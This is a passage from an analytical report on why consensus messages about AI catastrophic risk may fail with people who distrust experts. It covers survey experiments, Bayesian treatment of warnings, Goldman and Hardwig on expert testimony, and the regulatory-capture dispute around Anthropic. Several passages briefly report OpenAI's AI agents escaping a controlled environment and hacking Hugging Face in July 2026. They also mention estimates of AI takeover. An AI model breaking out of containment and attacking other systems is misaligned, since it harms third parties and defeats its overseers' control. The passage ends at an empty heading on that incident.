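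Merkley and Loewen also interviewed 4,910 of the respondents twice and found a similar gap in how individuals changed. They could not randomly assign distrust, so some related trait might explain part of the gap. But Canadian political leaders were not divided over the pandemic as American leaders were, so a gap like this can arise without partisan conflict.

In two further experiments, with about 2,500 people each, participants chose between invented news stories whose features varied at random. The most trusting people were 7 points more likely to pick a story if its headline featured an expert. This preference disappeared around the middle of the distrust scale. Distrustful people were indifferent to whether the headline featured an expert, a milder reaction than Merkley found among Americans.

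The reversal of the advice on masks caused no detectable fall in trust in experts. This suggests that AI researchers who have raised their estimates of the danger can say so publicly without necessarily losing trust.

### Larger corrections among people with low trust

The strongest evidence for consensus messages comes from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). In the summer of 2023, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three statements. The classic message was that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. An updated version added that 88% agree it is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

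Participants estimated the level of agreement among climate scientists before and after reading. In between, everyone read a paragraph about the science fiction film *Dune 2* to disguise the study's purpose. At the start, 72% of participants underestimated the agreement, and the average estimate was 12 points too low.

The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. The classic message had an effect of 0.47 on the estimate of agreement. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. The effects on people's own opinions were far smaller, at 0.10 for the belief that humans cause climate change, 0.06 for the belief that it is happening, and 0.05 for worry. By the same calculation, an effect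 of 0.05 puts the average reader above only 52% of the control group. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the evidence leaned slightly against any effect. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to people's beliefs, worry or support.

People who trusted climate scientists less raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than people who trusted them, and right-leaning people raised theirs slightly more than left-leaning people. Većkalov and colleagues had predicted that trust would make the message more effective. They attribute the result to distrustful people starting with lower estimates, which left more room for an increase. But among people who began with the same estimate, left-leaning people were still likely to raise theirs more. The larger increase among distrustful people is therefore no sign that they were more open to scientists.

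The paper compares participants by trust only on their estimates of how many scientists agree, not on their worry or support for action. Participants who began with low estimates shifted slightly more than others towards believing that climate change is real, which is indirect evidence that some low-trust people may have changed their own opinions. They did not shift more on worry or support.

The sample probably contained few people who were deeply hostile to experts. Most participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. About 68% had a university degree and 82% lived in urban areas. The survey also asked about trust in climate scientists only after people had read the message, which might have changed their answers. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, found that consensus messages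 shape how people see climate scientists as well as climate change.

Quitting the survey is one possible sign of annoyance, and fewer people quit right after the classic message (267) or the updated one (296) than after the sentence about dentists (368).

### How the results fit together

| | Merkley | Merkley and Loewen | Većkalov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,614 Americans on Mechanical Turk | 27,615 Canadians, with quotas for age, gender, language and region | 10,527 people in 27 countries, mostly volunteers |
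| Topic | Climate, nuclear power, modified food, fluoridation | COVID-19 | Climate |
| What experts communicated | That they agree | New advice on masks | That 97% agree |
| Whom the distrustful distrust | Several kinds of expert | Several kinds of expert and a health agency | Climate scientists |
| Outcome for distrustful people | Less support for the expert position | Little or no rise in mask wearing | Larger correction of the estimated agreement |

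The most important difference is in the outcome. Merkley asked whether people agreed with the experts, while Većkalov and colleagues compared trusting and distrustful people only on whether they knew what the experts thought. Someone can learn that 97% of climate scientists agree, report the figure correctly a few minutes later, and still think those scientists are wrong or bought. To a person who already suspects collusion, near-unanimity may even look like more evidence of it.

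The studies also define distrust differently. Ideology explains much of how Americans see climate scientists, so a person may distrust them for political reasons and still trust doctors and engineers. That person would count as distrustful in the 27-country study but not necessarily in Merkley's.

On nuclear power, modified food and fluoridation, the experts were reassuring people about a technology. Distrustful people have to become less wary to accept that reassurance, but more wary to accept a warning. Merkley's 9-point figure averages across the topics, so it doesn't show whether warnings provoke as much resistance as reassurances. The message about AI is a warning, like the one about climate change, but it also fits the suspicion of powerful companies that many distrustful people already have. An AI consensus message might therefore meet less resistance than Merkley's results suggest,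 though nobody knows.

However, AI is less politicised than climate change in the United States, which makes Merkley's study more relevant. People who have heard a party line on climate for twenty years can follow it. On less politicised topics, where Merkley argues that ideology does not explain enough of people's opinions, general distrust of experts can have more influence.

Most other research has found that backfire, in which a message moves people in the opposite direction, is rare. Large experiments on factual corrections seldom produced it. Većkalov and colleagues report that individual studies of consensus messages have found smaller, similar, larger and even reversed effects among conservatives, but that the most recent meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, found no difference by ideology. Those analyses do not settle the question, because ideology is only a rough substitute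 for distrust of experts. Still, Merkley's reversal is one result against a much larger body of evidence. Distrustful people will most likely accept that the experts agree but keep their own views. A backlash is more plausible where the surrounding debate is full of anti-elite language.

Outside experiments, most people may never come across a clear message that experts agree. For a dissertation, Merkley analysed more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where experts largely agree and found that the stories very rarely discussed the agreement. When it did appear, it was usually among the claims and counterclaims of polarising politicians. A separate analysis of more than 26,000 stories found that American climate scepticism was strongly associated with how often the news carried the positions of party leaders.

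### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested a consensus message about AI risk on people who distrust experts. The available studies cover neighbouring questions.

The study closest in method is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (Science Communication, February 2026). In its two experiments, people saw messages about scientists' agreement on the benefits of AI. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were associated with greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The effects on support and willingness were indirect, so they depend on the weaker, correlational part of the gateway model. Beliefs accounted for more of the effect among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and hope accounted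 for more among people who were confident that they do.

These experiments suggest that the gateway process can work for AI, at least when people are told that experts agree on its benefits. They give little reason to expect the same of a warning, because the emotion involved was hope. The public is also already worried about AI, so a message about its benefits has to counter that worry, whereas a warning does not.

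Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether messages about AI have different effects when they come from a scientist or a journalist. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI helps the environment, a message that it harms the environment, or no message. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The positive message raised ratings by about 20 points with either messenger. The negative message lowered them by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist.

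The choice of messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, the preference for a refrigerator with AI features. The message's content had much larger effects. People who read the negative message were about 5 points more supportive of regulating AI companies and about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the text was about energy use.

Brodeur and colleagues did not quite test whether people can leave scientists out of a warning without weakening it. The journalist in their experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on expertise, and they did not compare either messenger with a neighbour, a union or a politician. The results are also averages across all participants, so people who distrust scientists might have reacted differently from people who trust them.

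A Chinese experiment came closer to comparing sources of warnings about AI. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes 635 adults who each saw an invented social media post about a visible or invisible AI risk. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. Zhang measured trust in science before and after. Each of the 12 combinations of source and risk type had only about 53 people, too few to say much about a distrustful minority. The posts also did not claim a consensus.

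Other studies tested warnings about catastrophic risk but did not examine distrust. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports that awareness of the risk increased after people saw media items such as a video of Elon Musk's warnings and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while the only changes among the few self-described experts were decreases. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to reject expert authority.

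People can also approve of a message without changing their opinions. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* included a dummy among its arguments that AI might threaten humanity. The dummy claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

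### Why consensus is harder to claim for AI risk

The 97% figure for climate change comes from an analysis of published research and describes agreement about something already happening. The central claim about AI catastrophe is a probability of an unprecedented future event, and researchers' estimates of that probability differ enough to justify very different policies.

It is also unclear whose agreement should count. A reply in the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* points out that AI risk is not a field of study in the way climate science is. Technical AI researchers may be the best available experts, but they work on particular problems, and forecasting how the whole field will affect the world is a different skill. Counting only AI safety specialists makes the agreement look stronger, but a sceptic can fairly reply that people enter that specialty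 because they are already worried.

Some of the dissenters are as eminent as the people giving the warnings. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the large survey of AI researchers that produced the 5% median. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction" and distracts from more urgent harms. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. An audience that hears both views has to choose between experts, which is the task a consensus message is meant to spare them.

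Even specialists in AI risk differ about what to fear most. Saeri and colleagues asked their international panel to choose the three types of risk that most concerned them over the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus". The question concerned the near term, so we can infer little about how the panel would rank longer-term dangers.

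Reporting a weak consensus may be worse than reporting none. In the gateway model, people respond to the difference between the level of agreement they hear about and the level they expected, so a low figure could reduce concern among people who had assumed that nearly all scientists were worried. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* tested messages claiming 97% agreement against messages claiming 63%, on both climate change and genetically modified food, and concluded that changes in perceived consensus do shift people's beliefs. Većkalov and colleagues suspect that even 88% may have been too low to persuade people in their study. The 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development is striking news, but if it were used as a consensus message, opponents could point to the large minority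 who did not.

The public may also be more worried about AI than experts are. On climate change, many people are less worried than scientists are, and a consensus message raises their concern. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews research in which the public saw more risk in several technologies than specialists did. If that pattern holds for AI, an accurate account of average expert opinion could reassure some people. Many Americans already worry that AI might threaten human survival, and expert opinion has been changing, so a campaigner can't assume that the public underestimates how worried the experts are.

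The closest real-world example of a consensus message about AI is the 2023 expert statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons members of the public gave for rejecting it and suggested that the comparison itself may provoke a backlash. Some people may think pandemics or nuclear war matter more, or find the comparison hard to believe. As Rethink Priorities notes, people who disagree with the statement because they reject the comparison may still think AI is a serious danger.

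## When it is reasonable to discount a warning

A person may believe that experts are worried and still reasonably be unworried. Whether the warning should change their mind depends on how much more likely experts are to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't.

### Deference as an inference

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. For a warning, it is:

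posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if the risk is serious) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the warning counts as evidence for the claim. It is the probability of the warning being given if the claim is true, divided by the probability of it being given if the claim is false.

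Suppose three listeners each think there is a 10% chance that catastrophic risk from AI is serious, and then hear the same warning. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the listener thinks of the people warning | P(warning) if serious | P(warning) if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They rarely raise false alarms | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| They would say this either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
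| They have something to sell or a law to win | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 7% |

The warning moves a trusting listener's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 31%. A listener who thinks the experts would give the warning whether or not it were true learns nothing from it, just as nobody learns anything from a forecaster who predicts rain every day. These listeners all reason correctly from what they believe about the messenger, so repeating the warning more loudly won't make them agree.

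To treat a company's warning as evidence against the danger, a suspicious listener must assume more than that the company has a motive to warn. If the company is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning is no evidence either way. The ratio falls below 1 only if a warning is more likely when the danger is unreal. That could be so if a company that truly feared its product would keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, while a company with a harmless product would enjoy the publicity.

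Anyone who believes that warnings are more likely when a risk is not serious should find silence worrying. If the chance of silence is 50% when the risk is serious and 30% when it is not, silence should raise a 10% belief that the risk is serious to about 16%. Someone who is reassured by both warnings and silence is not treating either as evidence.

A ratio near 1 may explain what happened in the 27-country climate experiment, where people learned how many scientists agreed but barely changed their own opinions. The reversal Merkley found among the most distrustful Americans would require a ratio below 1, unless those people were reacting out of annoyance.

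### Why a long list of signatures may not help

Likelihood ratios multiply when warnings are independent. Five independent warnings with a modest ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises a 10% belief to about 46%. If the listener thinks the five signers belong to one club and repeat one another, the list counts as a single warning and raises the belief only to about 14%. Counting every name as independent also gives absurd results for long lists, since 20 such signatures would raise the belief above 99%.

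The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains when an additional expert adds evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence. The weight of a second expert's agreement depends on the chance that they agree with the first when the claim is true, divided by the chance that they agree when it is false. If a colleague would agree with the first expert 80% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the agreement adds no evidence even though the colleague doesn't follow the first expert blindly.

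Experts who are only partly independent still add some evidence. In the example of five signers, if the first has a ratio of 1.5 and each of the others adds a ratio of 1.1, belief rises to about 20%. Goldman describes two ways a second expert can earn this extra weight. The expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can look hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons and find that the reasons hold up.

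Some of the evidence about AI should count differently because its sources are not independent. The 241 language models that Kauk questioned learned from human writing, so their agreement on a median of 10% adds little to the human surveys. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study read one another's reasons before rating the risks again, so their second ratings are less independent but possibly better considered. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a small number of companies, share a professional culture and probably read much of the same material. But some of them have seen internal test results that outsiders have not, so their signatures add information.

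A signature list doesn't show what convinced each signer, whether they relied on different evidence, or how many people read the statement and declined to sign. Five people who changed their minds because of different evidence, and can explain why, should persuade a wary listener more than a thousand names under one sentence. Sceptics who repeat one another should be discounted in the same way. Goldman points out that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group.

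### Why everyone has to trust some experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is impossible to trust no expert at all. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, though he has evidence for neither. He could investigate either question, but life is too short to investigate everything.

Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, which makes the layperson's belief rational even if they can't understand the expert's reasons. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with "crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

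Hardwig concludes that laypeople may raise objections but must let the experts decide whether the objections are any good. He allows exceptions when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. In those cases, a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer. He thinks such objections matter more when they come from laypeople, because laypeople, unlike fellow experts, can't test a biased expert's argument directly and have only the expert's word to go on.

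By this standard, only some science-related populist beliefs are legitimate reasons for doubt. The claim that scientists collude with politics and business is the kind of objection Hardwig permits, although it still needs evidence. He rejects the claim that ordinary life experience is more reliable than scientists' estimates.

Hardwig concedes that when the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. His argument therefore supports deferring to AI researchers on the weak claim that the risk deserves attention, but it doesn't help a layperson choose between risk estimates of 1% and 50%.

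Hardwig holds that an expert's word gives a layperson a reason to believe a claim without being evidence that the claim is true. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that people depend on one another for knowledge but rejects this view of testimony. The odds calculation is consistent with Almassi's view, since it treats a warning as evidence like any other.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts share most of novices' biases. If that holds for forecasts about AI, the likelihood ratio of a warning could be close to 1 even when the expert is honest, meaning it should barely change a listener's belief. The same would apply to experts' reassurances, so Mizrahi's argument gives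 listeners no reason to become less worried than they were before hearing from the experts.

### Five tests for comparing experts

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other, and offers five kinds of evidence.

| Goldman's test | What a novice looks for | How it applies to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Who answers the other side's points | Useful where a debate is public, but it rewards polished speakers |
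| Agreement | How many other experts concur, and how independently | Most accept that the risk deserves attention, with wide disagreement on its size |
| Credentials | How other experts rate them | Turing Award winners stand on both sides |
| Interests | Who gains if the public believes them | Many on both sides have money or reputation at stake |
| Track record | Whose earlier claims proved right | Informative about intermediate predictions, not about catastrophe itself |

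Goldman recognises that a novice usually can't judge the technical premises of an expert's argument. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does, and can take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. In a debate about AI, a listener might check whether a sceptic explains why a particular test result is harmless or only calls the other side hysterical. Goldman warns, though, that quick, smooth answers may reflect coaching.

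Credentials do little to settle the AI dispute, since LeCun, a sceptic, holds the same Turing Award as Hinton and Bengio.

Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter with a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which examined research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, against 5% for studies funded by drug companies. A reader therefore learns little when a company praises its own drug, but criticism from the company would be striking. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then no colleague is in a position to expose it. Researchers across a field may exaggerate their findings to attract money, for example, and AI safety researchers and AI developers both compete for funding.

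Goldman thinks past performance may be the best guide to which experts to trust. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether it was right. Some predictions about AI have become checkable in the same way. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This should somewhat raise our trust in researchers who had predicted such escapes and lower it in those who had ruled them out.

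A prediction of catastrophe is harder to score, because by the time everyone can check it, it is too late to act. A quiet period is also weaker evidence against it than people might expect. Suppose a listener is evenly split between Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of AI takeover within three years at full speed and a sceptic's estimate of 1%. If three years pass at full speed without a takeover, the listener's confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 34% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99)), because he also gave a 50% chance of no takeover. If governments or companies slow development in the meantime, his forecast goes untested.

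Applying these tests well can take expertise, because a novice may not know which colleagues are independent or which past predictions were difficult. The tests are better for spotting a source that deserves little weight than for finding the one that deserves the most.

### Three readings of an insider warning

Insider warnings put the test of interests under the most strain, because people disagree about which way the interest points.

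An executive's warning can be read as an admission against interest. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, because people seldom make them unless they believe them. An executive who says that the company's main product might kill people risks lawsuits, lost customers and strict regulation. If such a person has a 40% chance of giving the warning when the danger is real and a 5% chance when it is not, the warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, and hearing it once raises a 10% belief in the danger to 47%.

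The warning can also be read as advertising. Saying that a system might overpower humanity implies that it is extraordinarily capable, which may attract investors, business customers and ambitious engineers. A general warning also does little harm to the company that issues it, because it applies to every AI company. This reading comes easily to the 74% of Americans who have little or no trust in AI company leaders.

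The last possibility is that the warning is a bid for rules that shut out rivals. This would be regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to suit itself. A company with lawyers and a safety department can comply with rules that a new competitor cannot afford to follow, so fear of the technology may protect its position.

An executive who warns about AI may sincerely fear the technology, profit from the attention and favour the rules that suit the company, all at the same time. Even a purely selfish motive would only make the warning poor evidence, so the listener would have to judge the risk by other means.

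### The dispute over regulatory capture

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (quoted in Lee (2025), *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). On October 14, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in reply (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

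Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

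The exemption is Amodei's best answer, because a law that doesn't apply to small companies can't be crushing them directly. His point about customers is weaker. Anthropic gains from start-ups that build on its models and could lose to ones that build competing models, so it might want to help the first group and hinder the second. The lost Chinese revenue shows that the company will give up revenue for some of its principles, but that principle was about national rivalry and is little evidence of whether the company fears losing control of AI. The warnings hadn't visibly hurt business either, as Amodei reported that annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

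The argument returned in 2026 over stronger proposals. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In August, the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei had privately predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated the charge of regulatory capture and said that a "DMV for AI" (the DMV licenses American drivers) would leave models waiting for approval.

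Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or spending level. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thinks large companies probably do find it easier to comply with regulation, but that this doesn't make regulation a mistake. He points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. This comparison counters the claim that safety rules must destroy competition, but it doesn't show what Amodei's motive was.

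Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are good advertising. He blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and fuelling opposition to data centres, which he said was making business difficult for AI companies. If he is right, the warnings cost the industry money, though they could still benefit Anthropic if its buyers are mostly businesses that care more about performance than public opinion. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause and blamed "a crisis of trust", adding that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

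The critics have interests too. Sacks and Baker are both investors and may benefit from lighter regulation. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his stake in Anthropic should apply a similar discount to reassurances from technology investors.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the rivals had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs traced the alleged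 coordination to the employees' July statement, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs do not claim that AI is safe. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the insiders' fear but distrusts their remedy. He said that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety.

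The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the lawsuit, but the executives had already addressed the legal problem. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could collude to stifle competition.

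President Trump asked why industry leaders would call for rules that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". People who treat such warnings as admissions against interest start from the same premise, but Trump concluded that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy".

The offer to slow down together is weak evidence of any one motive. Sincere executives who feared losing to a less careful rival would want a joint agreement, but so would executives who wanted to spend less on the race or freeze the market while they led it. The public statements of September 12 also don't prove an illegal deal, since rivals can endorse the same idea without an agreement.

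### Evidence that would separate the readings

Useful evidence is whatever one reading predicts and another does not.

| Evidence | If the fear is sincere | If it is advertising | If it is a bid to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds back a profitable model while its rivals carry on | Plausible | Unlikely, except for a brief and well-publicised delay | Unlikely |
| It publishes its own safety failures in detail | Likely | Likely only for failures that make the product look powerful | No clear prediction |
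| It supports rules that burden it more than its rivals | Likely | No clear prediction | Unlikely |
| It still supports them after losing its lead | Likely | No clear prediction | Unlikely |
| Private messages between executives | Express the same fear | Discuss publicity | Discuss competitors |

Some of this evidence has begun to appear. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, and Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A pause sets a company back while rivals continue, so it is stronger evidence than a speech. But OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing incident and may have wanted to limit its legal exposure. A longer pause that no scandal had forced would be more convincing.

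Anthropic's support for exemptions counts somewhat against the claim that it wants to crush start-ups. It doesn't settle the broader suspicion about its motives, because the rivals that matter most to Anthropic are large companies that the same rules cover. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps asking for strict rules if it falls behind. Its finances also give some reason for doubt, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public in August, with revenue reportedly running at $65 billion a year.

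The private messages might become public through the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs can demand relevant documents from the companies if the case gets past its early stages. Those documents would show whether executives talked about danger in private the way they did in public. Testimony from people who have given up their jobs or shares would also help, although a former employee may have a new career as a critic to protect.

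Until there is better evidence, a listener can give each reading some weight. Suppose they think there is a one-in-four chance that the warning comes from someone who rarely raises false alarms, and who would give it with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it isn't. They think there is a three-in-four chance that it comes from someone with a sales or lobbying motive, for whom the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. The overall probability of hearing the warning is then 0.575 whether or not the risk is serious, so the warning leaves a 10% belief in serious risk unchanged. If the chance of sincerity is one in two, the belief rises to about 14%. On these figures, a listener who thinks the insiders are probably self-interested should still become slightly more worried if they put the chance of sincerity above one in four.

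## Pointing to events instead of authorities

When an audience suspects that every insider has something to sell, a speaker can point to an event instead of a person. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Results from a small set of focus groups suggest that an account of this event made catastrophic risk plausible to American conservatives after warnings from AI company leaders had not.

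### Testimony and demonstration

Testimonial evidence relies on the credibility of whoever makes the claim. "Leading scientists fear that AI could escape human control" is testimony, and the 2023 statement on extinction was almost entirely testimony too. Demonstrative evidence describes what happened, or how someone reached a conclusion, in enough detail that a listener can follow the reasoning and look for mistakes. "A company reported a break-in to the police, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had done it" is closer to demonstration, because anyone can look up both announcements and compare them.

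The two terms, in this sense, come from Kim's (2025) University of Missouri doctoral dissertation, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*. Kim calls evidence demonstrative when its data, methods and reasoning are open. A forecast can therefore be demonstrative if the forecaster shows their work, while a frightening story with no sources is not, even if it is true.

Americans tend to say they prefer to be shown the evidence. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 71% said it was extremely or very important that information they consider factual explains how it was gathered. 60% said they would be likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, and 49% if scientists had verified it, down from 63% in 2020. Only 13% said the same of verification by a business, so an AI company's word counts for little by itself. A photograph or video would be enough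 for 29%. These answers describe how people would like to judge information, which may differ from how they actually judge it, and the published results don't separate people who distrust experts from everyone else.

### An experiment on showing the working

Kim tested the distinction on climate change, randomly assigning 1,435 American adults recruited online to one of five articles. Four predicted that rising seas would flood parts of Miami Beach almost daily by the end of the century. The fifth, for the control group, was about the Nobel Prize. AI's only role in the experiment was as the supposed author of some of the articles.

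Two of the Miami articles used testimony. They listed the institutions that support the forecast, explained why the UN's climate panel is a credible source, and quoted scientists on how strongly they agree. The other two explained why warming raises the sea, which instruments measure the rise, and how computer models turn the measurements into forecasts. All four began and ended with the same passages about Miami. Half of the Miami readers saw a human climate scientist's byline, and the other half saw ChatGPT's.

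Participants then rated how much they agreed with the article's claims about flooding, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who read any of the Miami articles scored 0.81 points higher than the control group. People who read the demonstrative version scored 0.20 points higher than those who read the testimonial one, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

The advantage was larger among people with less trust in scientists. It was 0.31 points for people one standard deviation below average trust, 0.15 for those at the average, and zero for those one standard deviation above it. This pattern is encouraging for campaigners facing distrustful audiences, but the low-trust estimate describes someone who was not very distrustful. Average trust was 5.51 and the standard deviation was 1.25, so that person scored about 4.3, which is slightly on the trusting side of neutral if this scale, like the study's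 others, ran from 1 to 7. Kim acknowledges that the study would have been more informative if it had deliberately recruited people who reject climate science.

Kim also asked participants whether the article had tried to manipulate them, make a decision for them or threaten their freedom to choose. Readers of the demonstrative version reported less of this pressure, by 0.32 points, but did not find the article significantly more credible. Kim concludes that demonstrative evidence persuades mainly because it doesn't tell people what to believe. The figures support a weaker claim, because reduced pressure accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.20-point advantage and Kim couldn't randomise how much pressure readers felt. Still, the result fits the science-related populist's resentment of scientists' authority to say what is true.

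Showing the working did not increase support for policies such as carbon taxes, which was about the same in all the groups, including the control group. Kim attributes this to the articles never describing how a policy would reduce the flooding. The ChatGPT byline also made no overall difference to agreement or policy support, although readers rated the articles that carried it as less credible.

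Kim's dissertation reports that an earlier study, by Kim and Liu in 2024, found the opposite among people with no trust in climate scientists, the audience that matters most here. They responded better to a consensus message than to an explanation of the causes of warming. Kim suggests that the results differ because the 2024 explanation left out how scientists collect and analyse data, and because the study measured trust with a single question. Either reason could be right, but the conflicting results should make campaigners cautious, as they leave it unclear whether demonstration works on the most hostile listeners.

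The other finding is that readers in Kim's pilot studies struggled to tell the two kinds of evidence apart. In the third pilot, people rated how well their article explained its data and methods. The testimonial article scored 5.00 out of 7, and the article with a real explanation scored 5.13. Apparently, hurried readers, at least, can mistake a list of impressive institutions for an explanation. Kim had to rewrite the articles before the difference was clear to people.

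### The Hugging Face incident

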